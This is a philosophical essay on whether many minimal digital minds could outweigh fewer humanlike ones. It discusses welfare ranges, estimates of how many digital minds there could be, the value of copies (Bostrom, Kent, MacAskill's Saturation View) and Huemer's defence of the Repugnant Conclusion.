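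But according to a summary of Shriver's report, *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, there is no straightforward evidence, and no compelling conceptual argument, that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities relevant to welfare, either within a species or between species. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published the report, recommends combining neuron counts with other measures instead of relying on them alone or dismissing them.

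The Moral Weight Project estimates the "welfare ranges" of farmed animals. An animal's welfare range is roughly the distance between the most intense pain and the most intense pleasure it could feel, compared with the same distance in a human. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, the researchers reviewed 90 traits in 11 species and estimated about 52% of the human range for pigs and 33% for chickens, with a median of about 7% for bees. These figures are much higher than neuron counts would suggest, and they seem at first to support premise 3.

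We can make a rough comparison of animals' welfare ranges relative to the food they eat. A chicken eats about 300 kilocalories a day and a person about 2,250, so one person's food would feed seven or eight chickens, whose combined welfare range is about two and a half times a person's. The same food would feed nearly 70,000 bees, with a combined range almost 5,000 times a person's. A pig eats slightly more than a person and has only about half the range, so it has less welfare range per calorie. Shrimp, crayfish and salmon fall between bees and chickens on this measure. On the median figures, welfare range per calorie falls as animals eat more, as we would expect if welfare grows more slowly than the food needed to support it.

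These results deserve little weight. Rethink Priorities assumes that hedonism is true and that the animals are sentient. For bees the plausible range runs from 0 to 46%, and at 0 feeding more bees adds no welfare. Even for chickens it runs from 0.2% to 87%. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, which records the review of the traits, reports many unknowns. Researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and they know less about most invertebrates than about land vertebrates. Many of the least understood traits are the affective ones, which concern feelings and so matter most here.

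A wide range also doesn't guarantee a good life. The estimates assume that an animal's best pleasures are as intense as its worst pains. If evolution made intense pain more useful than intense pleasure, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, much of an animal's range may be negative welfare. The owner needs to know how much welfare a small mind would actually have, but its range measures only how far its welfare could vary.

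### Whether bigger minds can feel more

A theoretical argument for favouring small minds also comes from a critique of Shulman and Bostrom, who think that engineers might build minds capable of far more intense pleasure than any human can feel. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* casts doubt on this. It is notoriously hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure more intense than another's, and the post suggests that, on one of the best solutions to this problem, every mind that can feel pleasure has the same maximum intensity.

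If a larger mind cannot feel more intense pleasure, two minds that spend the same length of time at the maximum have equal welfare, however many resources they use. In the illustration above, a would then be 0, so a million minds of size 1 would have a total welfare of 1,000,000, while a thousand minds of size 1,000 would have a total of 1,000. But this argument would favour whichever mind can feel pleasure using the fewest resources, and we have no reason to think that mind would be sapient.

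Another problem for the argument is that minds may differ in how their worst pain compares with their best pleasure. Suppose my worst pain is 20 times as intense as my best pleasure, and your worst pain is 40 times as intense as your best pleasure. If we put our best pleasures at the same point on a scale, our worst pains will be at different points, and if we match the pains, the pleasures won't match. So we cannot make all minds equal at both ends. After a commenter raised this, the argument's author conceded that it probably defeats the simple version of the proposal. Shulman and Bostrom have a different reply, which is that a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. It is unclear what this greater amount would be, but the idea doesn't seem obviously impossible.

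Experts are also divided. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with backgrounds in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They asked what share of digital minds' total welfare, ten years after the first digital mind is created, would come from super-beneficiaries with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common answer was 0%.

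Some respondents thought that extra computing power might make a mind's behaviour more sophisticated, or let it distinguish more finely between similar states, without proportionally increasing how well or badly its life could go. Others thought that human beings may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects, so still larger gains might be possible. The low median is weak evidence for either side, because several respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years or would make money from doing so, and those doubts don't bear on which minds produce the most welfare.

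### How many digital minds there could be

The number of possible digital minds is R/c, so we could calculate it if we knew how much computation there will be (R) and how much each mind needs (c). Shiller notes that Bostrom took this approach in 2003. Shiller uses a version of it as one of two methods for estimating how many digital minds there will be up to 2050.

In his other method, he estimates how many digital minds people will want as friends, secretaries, researchers, game characters, robots and other products, then adds up the results. The medians are about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is much higher, at 12 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios have enormous numbers of artificial workers or inhabitants of simulated worlds. His high figure for 2050 is 91 billion, though he gets it by assuming that every kind of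 product reaches its upper estimate at once.

In the computation-based method, Shiller projects how many arithmetic operations per second the world's AI chips could perform, assumes that some fraction goes to digital minds, and divides that share by the amount one mind needs. In his moderate scenario for 2050, the chips can perform about 3.25 × 10²⁵ operations per second. If 0.01% of this goes to digital minds, they share 3.25 × 10²¹ operations per second.

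Shiller observes that a given amount of computation could run one very complicated mind or a vast number of very simple ones. He borrows Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching the abilities of a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would allow about 3 million minds. A small language model, Llama-2 7B, needs only about 1.4 × 10¹² operations to process a hundred tokens, or fragments of text. If a mind could run on that much computation each second, the same chips could hold about 2.3 billion minds, roughly 700 times as many. Across all his scenarios for 2050, the results range from about a thousand minds to more than 200 trillion.

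Neither benchmark is an estimate of the minimum that sapience requires. If that minimum is much less than a small language model uses, even more minds would be possible, and making identical copies might be the cheapest way to create them. But Shiller is estimating how many digital minds people will want for their own purposes, such as friendship. Someone trying to create as many as possible would continue after that demand was met.

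Caviola and Saad instead asked about collective capacity for welfare. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long after its creation all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. The median answers were 1 year for a thousand humans, 2 years for a million, 5 years for a billion and 10 years for a trillion. A minority expected it to take far longer, which raised the mean for a trillion to about 498 years, even excluding those who said it would never happen.

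One respondent argued that a trillion minds as demanding as human brains would need 10²⁷ operations per second, and that we may well have that much effective computing power when the first digital mind appears. Shiller's projections make this look optimistic. Only his most optimistic scenario reaches that figure by 2050, and reaching it would take a large share of the world's AI chips. However, the respondent also counted software improvements, which would let the same chips do more.

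The survey is even less informative about minimal minds, because Caviola and Saad told respondents to ignore digital minds with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human. They did this partly to avoid disagreements about large populations of very simple minds. One respondent expected lesser minds to appear first and to become so numerous that their total capacity for welfare matched humanity's within a year or two. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are especially likely or important.

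Neither study measures welfare. Shiller counts systems that show enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence, and he does not assume that they feel anything. He also tries giving more weight to systems that show more of the traits and run for longer, but this weighting is a rule of thumb, not a theory of welfare. Caviola and Saad report guesses about capacity for welfare, and a mind with a great capacity might still have a terrible life. When they asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, the median answer was slightly positive, but about a fifth of respondents expected it to be negative.

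Large numbers of minimal minds would not show that such minds produce welfare efficiently. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes this objection to Shulman and Bostrom, who list the ease of copying digital minds among the reasons to expect super-beneficiaries. A trillion digital minds might have more total welfare than eight billion people only because they use far more resources. To support premise 3, we would need to know how much welfare other uses of those resources could produce.

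## Whether copies and near-copies add value

If minimal minds are programs, the easiest way to make a million of them is presumably to write one and copy it. Under Premise 2, the owner can then multiply the welfare of one mind by a million. Someone who rejects this multiplication might say that a million identical runs produce only one experience. Or she might accept that there are a million experiences but deny that the later ones are worth as much as the first.

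### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains that are in the same conscious state and identical down to the last atom. Duplication is the thesis that the brains produce two distinct streams of experience that feel the same, while Unification is the thesis that they both produce a single stream. Neither thesis is about personal identity, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share one experience.

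Bostrom thinks the disagreement between Duplication and Unification is more than verbal, because it affects what we may do. If Unification is true, exact copies of a brain state produce only one experience, so copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, and the copy's pain is no reason against making it. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere, which is very hard to believe.

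Cosmology makes the problem worse. The universe is quite likely infinite, and random processes have some chance of producing a brain in any given state. If the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state would exist somewhere, whatever we did. If Unification is also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because each experience would occur anyway.

Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. If the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin, nearly everyone who measures it gets 2.7, and a few people get 3.1 by mistake, so a reading of 2.7 is evidence that the temperature is 2.7. But if every possible observation occurs somewhere and Unification counts each one only once, readings of 3.1 are just as common as readings of 2.7. Bostrom adds that, on Unification, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters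 a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

These arguments show that Unification has consequences that are hard to accept, but they do not show how matter gives rise to experience. Bostrom admits that defenders of Unification could look for other ways to block these consequences. He found only one explicit defender, Zuboff, who imagines surgeons exchanging two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. You never seem to move, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whether we say that the brains swapped places or swapped their matter.

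In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) takes Unification more seriously. He suggests that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then physical facts about the system, including how many copies of it exist, should make no difference to the experience. He also finds it hard to say what counts as a single copy, because we could imagine dividing every wire of a computer lengthwise and describe the result as several computers running in parallel.

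### A computer split in half

Bostrom's earlier paper offers an answer to the puzzle about wires. In a computer that runs a conscious program, we can imagine a plane running along the length of a copper wire, with no current crossing it. We could put a thin sheet of insulation where the plane is, then pull the two halves of the wire apart. If we did this to every wire, memory cell and logic gate, we would have two separate computers running the same program and, by Duplication, two streams of experience where there was one.

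The second stream cannot appear when we merely imagine the plane, or when we pull the halves apart, since by then they already work independently. The only remaining step is adding the insulation. Before it goes in, current would flow across the plane if something blocked the upper half of the wire. Afterwards it could not, and the two halves would compute different things if they received different inputs. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds in a system depends on what *would* happen in it, as well as what does happen.

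The owner could then double the number of minds by slitting her wires and insulating the halves. She would need no more copper or power, because Bostrom stipulates that the strength of the current plays no part in the computation. It is hard to believe that some insulation could do as much good as a second computer, and this might be a reason to doubt Duplication. But two computers a mile apart, each running a mind in agony, surely contain twice as much agony as one, and it is hard to see what step other than slitting the wires could have doubled it.

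Engineers could also add the insulation gradually. If they insulate one component at a time, a separate fragment of experience appears once a large enough stretch of circuit has been independent for long enough, so each fragment occurs either once or twice. They could instead put a very thin sheet of insulation through the whole machine and slowly thicken it, so that signals cross it less and less often. No part of the experience would then double before the rest, and any thickness chosen as the point where one mind became two would be arbitrary.

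A single computer can raise the same difficulty. Suppose each of its logic gates gives the right output only 99% of the time, but on one run they all happen to get it right. As the gates are made less reliable, such a run gradually changes from a computation into a coincidence. Bostrom infers that experience comes in fractional quantities, so a machine might support 0.85 of a mind. A pain of quantity 0.3 would feel exactly like a pain of quantity 1, and there would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has it than when two do.

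One could say instead that there is no fact about how many minds such a machine contains. Bostrom replies that fractions would make our concept of a mind more precise. Premise 2 could still hold with fractional minds, since the owner can multiply by fractions too. But if unreliable parts were cheaper, she would have to check that the savings outweighed the loss in quantity of experience.

### Models, instances and conversations

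Chatbots raise a similar counting problem. A company trains one model, which is essentially a large file of numbers, and loads it onto many machines. Each running copy, called an instance, may process many conversations at once. Suppose one model runs as 100 instances that handle a total of 10,000 conversations. If any minds are present, there might be 1, 100 or 10,000.

Bostrom's test seems to support counting each conversation separately, because if one user had typed something else, only that conversation would have gone differently. But the conversations on an instance all use the same stored numbers, and altering those would alter every conversation, whereas the two halves of a slit wire share nothing. The test also concerns processes that run side by side, so it doesn't settle whether a conversation that stops today and resumes next week involves one mind or two.

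Some of this makes no difference on the total view. If the welfare in a life is the sum of the good and bad in its moments, then 100 long lives and 10,000 short ones with the same moments have the same total welfare. The owner of a program could restart it every second and claim a new mind each time, but she would not add any welfare. To assess Premise 2, we therefore need to count experiences more than minds.

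### Alice a million times, or a million people once

Even if two identical runs produce two experiences, the second might be worth less than the first. In a thought experiment by Kent, Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and terminally ill, but their brains are intact. We have just enough time to scan them and continue their lives as emulations, which are programs that reproduce the workings of a brain. We can either emulate N different people once each or emulate Alice living the same life N times.

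Kent removes the usual reasons for preferring one option. All the lives would be equally good. Each emulation has a rich simulated world, never learns of the others, and has no effect on anyone outside. The random events in Alice's world come from a fixed list, so all her lives are exactly alike. Kent finds no good reason to care whether the lives run side by side or one after another. If each life has value V and values simply add, both options are worth NV, and we should prefer copying Alice because it would probably be cheaper, since it takes only one scan.

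Kent names two views that reject the idea that N copies of a mind are worth N times as much as one. *Replication futility* holds that emulating Alice N times is no more valuable than emulating her once. *Replication inferiority* holds only that it is less valuable than emulating N different people. If one emulation is worth V, the N copies are worth V on the first view and may be worth anything less than NV on the second.

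One intuition in favour of futility is that once Alice's life is part of the history of the universe, repeating it adds nothing. Kent points out that someone can feel this while accepting that each run is a separate experience. He also reads Derek Parfit as leaning this way. Parfit thought that being replaced by two future duplicates would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though the duplicates would have twice as many years of life between them.

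Kent finds it hard to escape the thought that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He recognizes that diminishing returns don't explain this. An eleventh orange pleases us less than the first because we get tired of eating oranges, but nobody gets tired of Alices, because nobody meets them, and no Alice remembers having lived before. He says that if someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, he would be at best mildly grateful to hear that the same year would run again elsewhere. It might also be unfair to give Alice N lives and everybody else none.

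These considerations are weaker in the owner's case. Nobody is waiting to be scanned, so she treats no one unfairly by running the same minimal mind a million times. Kent's muted gratitude shows at most that a repeated year is worth little to *him*, not that it is worth little to the one who lives it again and enjoys it as much as the first did. That leaves only the judgment about how the two universes compare, which many people will share and some will not.

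### Slightly different copies

If exact copies add nothing, the owner could change each copy a little, but Kent argues that this would barely help. Suppose that once or twice in Alice's life a glitch briefly alters the shade of a single point in her visual field, with no further effects. Her life would be worth almost exactly as much as it would have been without the glitch. The same should hold for N lives together, so N copies with different tiny glitches should be worth almost exactly as much as N perfect copies. If futility is true of exact copies, then it is very nearly true of near-copies, and the same goes for inferiority.

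He imagines explaining this to an artificial intelligence tasked with filling the universe with valuable lives. Left to itself, it would find the easiest life to emulate and run it everywhere. If we told it only that identical lives have no independent value, it would produce trivial variations on one life. We would have to tell it how similar two lives can be before the second counts for less, and nobody knows how to do that.

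Kent's argument assumes that value changes gradually as lives become more alike. Someone could accept that and argue in reverse that two people whose lives differ only in the shade of one point surely matter about twice as much as one of them, so two exact copies do too. The assumption is consistent with both arguments. But if it is true, anyone who accepts futility must think that the value of a pair of lives rises gradually from V to 2V as the second becomes less like the first, so some pairs of different people are worth only 1.5V.

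Kent warns that such claims about people could become thinly coded attempts to dehumanise disliked groups. He suggests we can plausibly treat any two present-day human lives as infinitely far apart, but he doubts that this can hold for every population. If the space of possible lives is compact (roughly, if a finite number of regions can cover it, however small we make the regions), then once there are more lives than regions, at least two lives must fall into the same region. A large enough population must therefore contain near-copies, however hard its creators try to avoid them.

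### The Saturation View

*The Saturation View* (April 2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, builds a population axiology around the value of variety. The idea came out of joint work with Christian Tarsney. MacAskill introduced the draft in a forum post of the same name, where he calls it a relatively quick first version that he expects to revise.

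The draft compares two worlds with the same vast number of individuals. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, some slightly better than others, and hardly any two are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but nearly every standard axiology disagrees, because nearly all of them accept two principles:

- Pareto: if the same individuals exist in two worlds, and one world is at least as good for each of them and better for someone, it is the better world.
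- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose three people lead very different lives at levels 10, 9 and 8. By Pareto, raising the second and third to 10 without making their lives any more alike would make the world better. By Anonymity, that improved world is as good as a world of three copies of the first person, all at 10. The world of three copies is therefore better than the original world. Anyone who prefers Variety must reject Pareto or Anonymity, and MacAskill restricts both to comparisons between worlds with the same types of experience or life.

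He then pictures the possible types of experience as points on a map, with similar types close together. An experience's type does not include how good it is for the one who has it. Each good experience lights up its point on the map and the area around it, and better experiences light them more strongly. The first few experiences in an area make it much brighter, later ones add less and less, and the brightness approaches a ceiling without reaching it. Bad experiences light a separate map in the same way. The value of a world is the total brightness of the good map minus the total brightness of the bad one.

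### A map with nine cells

The draft illustrates this with a square grid of nine cells. The eight outer cells stand for types of experience with welfare of at least 0.01, for better or worse, and the central cell stands for a single type with welfare closer to zero. An experience of an outer type divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. An experience of the central type lights only its own cell. If a cell has received x units in all, its brightness is:

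φ(x) = x / (x + 1)

One unit gives a brightness of 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives 1.

For example, a world might contain two good experiences of type red, worth 3 and 5, one of type purple, worth 6, and one bad experience of type turquoise, worth −4. Red is in a corner, purple is in the middle of an adjoining side, and turquoise is in another corner. The red experiences together add 2 units to each of four cells, and the purple one adds 1 unit to each of six cells, including those four. Those four cells therefore have 3 units each and a brightness of 0.75, and the other two have 1 unit each and a brightness of 0.5, for a total brightness of 4. Turquoise adds 1 unit to each of four cells on the bad map, giving each a brightness of 0.5, for a total of 2. The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

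In this model, copies of a single experience are always worth less than 6 in total, however many there are, because no type of experience reaches more than six cells. The value of a world with every type can get as close to 9 as we like.

We can put the owner's choice on the same grid. Suppose each minimal mind has one experience worth 0.001 and each humanlike mind has one worth 0.5, which keeps the ratio of 1 to 500. On the total view, a million minimal minds are worth 1,000 and a thousand humanlike minds are worth 500. On the grid, the minimal minds all fall in the central cell and add 1,000 units to it, so together they are worth about 0.999, and even a trillion of them would be worth less than 1. If the thousand humanlike minds are spread evenly over the eight outer types, they are worth about 8.8.

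### Why barely good lives cannot fill the map

The minimal minds score poorly here because the model gives them only one cell. Suppose instead that experiences worth 0.001 occur in all nine types, each counting only toward its own cell, and that the million minds are spread evenly. Each cell would then receive about 111 units, for a total value of about 8.92, slightly more than the humanlike minds achieve. With enough barely good minds, the total could exceed that of any finite population of excellent ones, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again. A ceiling on value does not prevent this, because barely good lives could approach the ceiling too.

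MacAskill therefore adds a condition, *low-welfare confinement*, which requires that experiences with welfare just above zero, however numerous and well arranged, cannot cover as much of the map as better experiences can. This condition does not follow from the value of variety. Forethought's draft says we can see it as motivated by the desire for an axiology with attractive results, including avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

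He defends it in two ways. First, he says that the map records only variety worth having, and that our reaction to a world of barely good lives shows that its variety isn't worth much. This makes the theory consistent with our intuitions, but the theory then can't be a reason to trust them. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill calibrates the map to the intuitions that he and his collaborators endorse, rather than basing it on independent facts about the world.

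The other defence is that low-welfare experiences are less varied. The range of welfare just above zero is tiny compared with everything above it, so we might expect little variety there. But this fits poorly with the rule that welfare is not part of an experience's type. If riding a bicycle at welfare 0.001 is the same type of experience as riding one at welfare 10, a narrow range of welfare need not mean a narrow range of types. MacAskill's better argument is that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, have no barely good form. A commenter on the forum post *The Saturation View* calls the condition an ad hoc patch and finds it equally plausible that barely good lives are *more* diverse than very good ones.

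The condition also excludes less than it seems to. MacAskill is inclined to place experiences, rather than whole lives, on the map. A life whose great joys and great miseries almost cancel out would then be barely good as a whole, yet its joys could fall anywhere on the map. He accepts that vast numbers of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a large population of excellent ones, and does not find this repugnant. By the same reasoning, a minimal mind that felt one second of intense bliss and then stopped might have a barely good life without being subject to confinement.

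### Whether variety matters if nobody notices it

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies in *The Saturation View*, a follow-up post responding to comments on the draft, that the claim that Variety is better is about the pattern of value in the world, not what is good for each individual. Anyone who thinks that art or the natural environment has value of its own already makes claims of this kind.

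He also asks whether you would rather have an extremely long life filled with many kinds of wonderful experience or repeat, over and over, the single best moment you are capable of. He thinks many of us would choose the variety, even if boredom were impossible. He suggests that if we want variety within a life, an impartial observer should want it across lives as well.

In a reply to that follow-up on the forum version of *The Saturation View*, a reader changes the example so that you remember none of your earlier experiences. The reader would then always choose an amazing experience over a slightly less amazing one, without knowing which they had already had. This seems closer to the owner's case, since minimal minds would not remember one another's lives. It is hard to imagine a life of endless repetition without also imagining that we would notice it.

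### Suffering that hardly counts

On the Saturation View, repeated bad experiences count for less and less, just as repeated good ones do, and MacAskill regards this as the view's main problem. Suppose a torture is an experience worth −4 in a corner of the nine-cell grid. The first such torture lowers the value of the world by 2. After 9,999 identical ones, the next lowers it by only about 0.00000004, and all further tortures of that type, however many, could together lower it by no more than about 0.0004. A single minimal mind with an experience worth 0.001 would raise it by about 0.001 if nothing good had yet lit the central cell. The view therefore implies that creating that mind along with any number of further tortures would be better than creating nothing.

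A commenter on the forum post objects that torture is no less bad for the victim because others have suffered in the same way. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and does not claim to have solved it. He replies that any theory that limits how bad things can get has a similar problem if we maximise expected value. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty and that it already contains enormous suffering. You can arrange to add one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. If additional suffering counts for little once there is enough of it, maximising expected value means you should do this.

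That shows other theories share the problem, which helps MacAskill somewhat but doesn't answer anyone who finds the result monstrous. He could let bad experiences add up without limit and discount only good ones. But then a tiny chance of a vast enough amount of suffering would outweigh near-certain bliss for everyone, and enough lives with slightly negative welfare could outweigh any number of blissful ones. He could instead treat all suffering as a single type. This avoids the strange result that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one with the same amount of identical torture, but the disvalue of suffering would still approach a limit.

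MacAskill also tries to limit the cases in which additional suffering counts for little. By default, he assumes that value adds up almost exactly as on the total view until near-copies become extremely numerous. If it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half the maximum, the ten-thousandth torture is practically as bad as the first. The implausible result remains possible in principle, but only for numbers so large that he thinks our intuitions about them may be unreliable.

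### What distant strangers have to do with it

If near-copies are worth less, the value of creating a mind depends on who else exists. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a comment on another theory, calls an axiology *non-separable* if facts about the people already in a population can affect which of two additions to it is better. Critics of such axiologies often ask why the lives of ancient Egyptians or aliens should affect whether we create someone now.

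MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety must accept some dependence of this kind, since a world is varied only if its members differ. He limits the dependence by supposing that each experience covers only a tiny part of the map. The Egyptians then matter to our choice only if the new lives would be very like theirs. He adds that if exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem quite natural to prefer creating something new.

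This is less reassuring for minimal minds than for humanlike ones. There are presumably far fewer ways to build the simplest sapient mind than a complicated one, so other civilisations with computers are more likely to have arrived at the same design. The owner would then need to know which minds were running on computers in other galaxies before she could say how much good her own computer would do.

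In an infinite universe, the view faces a problem like the one Bostrom found for Unification. If every type of experience already occurs infinitely often, the whole map may be as bright as possible, so nothing we do could brighten it. MacAskill grants that we may live in such a universe. He prefers to measure brightness with hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. One more good experience would then add an infinitesimal amount of brightness, and we could say that preventing a famine is better than causing one. But it would be odd for the difference to be infinitesimal, since the total view was supposed to be the theory that goes wrong in extreme cases.

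### Whether simple minds can differ enough

If Unification is true and the owner runs a million identical programs, she produces only one experience. She can easily produce a million by showing each mind a slightly different shade of red, because experiences that differ even slightly count separately. MacAskill notes that someone who accepts both Unification and the total view should want a huge number of almost identical lives with trivial variations.

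Kent's argument and the Saturation View are harder to evade, because both require minds to be dissimilar, not just distinct. Distinct states are easy to supply. A mind with only 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 possible states, enough to start each of the million minds in a different one. The nine-neuron network described by Herzog and colleagues can settle into an unlimited number of states. Yet nobody would expect it to have an unlimited variety of lives, since most of those states might differ only in a bit that doesn't affect what it feels or does.

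Suppose only 10 of the 20 bits affect what a minimal mind's life is like. There are then 1,024 kinds of life, each with nearly a thousand near-copies. If near-copies add nothing, the million minds are worth 1,024 instead of 1,000,000, while the thousand humanlike minds, which all differ from one another, are still worth 500,000. With 19 such bits, there would be 524,288 kinds, and the minimal minds would be worth more again. A few bits could therefore decide which group is worth more, but only if each combination of them made for a life as different from the others as Alice's is from Bob's. That is hard to believe of a mind with just enough capacity to be aware of itself and act for a reason.

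Minds could also differ because of their surroundings. For example, one might do sums while another watches the stars. But simulating a richer environment takes more computing power, and so does simulating a mind that can respond to it. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up suggests that if relationships with people unlike ourselves are part of a good life, it might be best to copy a whole community, and that endless copies of an improved Earth seem much less objectionable than endless copies of one person. That may be right, but such a varied community would take a lot of computing power to simulate, and its members would need to be more than minimally sapient.

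Kent suggests that barely good lives might all be drab in the same way. If so, futility or inferiority would offer a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Minimal minds seem a better example than barely good human lives, because they are simple as well as badly off. But the same reasoning applies to animals. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life is really very different from another's, and asks the same about cows and sheep. Someone who discounts the millionth minimal mind because it is so like the others should presumably discount the millionth sheep too.

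A million copies may in any case be too few for the discount to matter. MacAskill's default assumptions imply that near-copies lose much of their value only when there are trillions of trillions of trillions of them. On those assumptions, a million identical minimal minds would count for almost exactly a million times as much as one, so the owner would lose almost nothing by filling her computer with copies of a single mind. The discount would become serious only if someone kept copying that mind across the galaxies, as a duty to create as many as possible would require.

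## The case for ranking vast numbers of barely good lives highest

If every copy counts in full, the owner's million minimal minds have twice the total welfare of her thousand humanlike ones. Premise 4 then implies that filling the machine with minimal minds gives the better outcome, even though each has a life barely worth living. Many people would rather reject premise 4 than accept this conclusion.

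In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compares the larger population to a vast heap of bottles, which can hold a great mass of milk even if each bottle contains only one drop.

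The owner's machine is too small for Parfit's example, but the arithmetic is the same at any scale. Ten billion humanlike minds would use 10 trillion units of capacity and have a total welfare of 5 trillion. The same capacity could run 10 trillion minimal minds, with a total welfare of 10 trillion.

Parfit points out that the conclusion also seems to follow from the Simple View, a weaker claim than the total view, so rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid it. On the Simple View, anyone whose life is worth living makes the world in one way better by existing. If each barely good life makes the world slightly better, it seems that enough of them could make it better than any number of excellent lives would.

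### From a thousand minds to a million

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, derives the conclusion without assuming the total view. We can follow his argument with the owner's figures.

| Population | Who exists | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 minds at 500 | 500 | 500,000 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 at 501, and 1,000,000 more at 1 | about 1.5 | 1,501,000 |
| Z | all 1,001,000 at 2 | 2 | 2,002,000 |

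He relies on three principles:

- Benign addition: if we make everyone in a population better off and also add some people with good lives, the result is better.
- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two populations have the same members, and one has more total welfare, a higher average and a more equal distribution, it is better.
- Transitivity: if one outcome is better than another, and that one is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

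A+ is better than A by benign addition, since the original thousand each gain a unit and the million newcomers have good lives. Z is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism, since everyone ends up equal and total welfare is higher. A thousand minds lose 499 units each and a million gain one unit each, for a net gain of 501,000. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

Tännsjö (2020) defends a similar series of steps in *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*. First, we add people, which leaves the existing people better off overall, and the new people are glad to exist. We then redistribute welfare so that the worse off gain more than the better off lose.

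This sequence ignores the limit on the owner's resources. In A, the humanlike minds already fill her machine, so A+ would need about twice its capacity, and she couldn't fit the minds in Z either. But the principles rank outcomes whether or not she can bring them about, and we can change the figures so that the sequence ends with an outcome she can create. In the new A+, the original thousand are at 501 and 999,000 others are at 0.1, for a total of 600,900. In the new Z, all one million are at 1, so the total is 1,000,000 and everyone is equal. The million minimal minds that fit into her machine are therefore better than the thousand humanlike ones. She still can't create A+, but she doesn't need to. Huemer notes that we can construct a suitable A+ whenever Z has even slightly more total welfare than A.

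In the original version of the argument, the lives of the people in A stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that this version therefore claims only that A+ is not worse than A, and that the rest follows only if we can fully compare the populations. Parfit came to doubt that we can. He thinks a career as a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than one as a doctor, and the career as a doctor might be no worse than one as a slightly more successful writer, yet the first writing career is clearly worse than the second. "Not worse than" would then fail to be transitive. Huemer avoids this problem by giving the people in A a small benefit, so he can claim that A+ is *better*.

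### Where critics leave the argument

The average view conflicts with benign addition, because average welfare falls from 500 to about 1.5. So do views with a critical level, on which lives just above zero do not improve the world. Huemer thinks rejecting benign addition is hard to defend. Judging only by self-interest, everyone in A+ would prefer it to A, the original thousand because they are better off and the newcomers because they would rather have a slightly good life than none. One might object that a being who never exists has no welfare to compare. Huemer replies that we should then consult only the original thousand, who still prefer A+.

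Other critics accept A+ but object to Z. Parfit once suggested that an outcome is worse if any of the best things in life disappear from it, even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. On MacAskill's Saturation View, moving everyone to a level just above zero can lose more value than the extra welfare adds. These views imply that one population can be worse than another even though its members are equally well off and it has higher total and average welfare. Huemer points out that almost nobody thinks equality is bad in itself.

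That leaves transitivity, which Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject. Transitivity also fails on Jan Narveson's view, if we read it as a view about which outcomes are better. Suppose Z can be better than A only if it is better for someone. The original thousand fall from 500 in A to 2 in Z. The others have no welfare in A to compare with their welfare in Z, so Z is worse than A. But A+ is better than A because the original thousand gain. If Z is also better than A+, the ranking is circular.

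Huemer offers two arguments against such circles. In one, I think Z is better than A+, A+ is better than A, and A is better than Z, and I care enough about each difference to pay a little for the better outcome. If I start with A, you can charge me to exchange it for A+, then for Z, then for A again, leaving me with what I started with and less money. Some philosophers reply that it may not always be rational to choose the better of two options.

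The other argument compares combinations of outcomes and involves no choices. Suppose there are four unrelated outcomes, P, Q, R and S, where P is better than Q, Q is better than R, R is better than S, and S is better than P. P and R together should be better than Q and S together, since P is better than Q and R is better than S. But Q and S together should also be better than P and R together, since Q is better than R and S is better than P. These conclusions contradict each other. This argument seems stronger than the one about money, though someone who thinks an outcome's value depends on what we compare it with might deny that we can combine the comparisons in this way.

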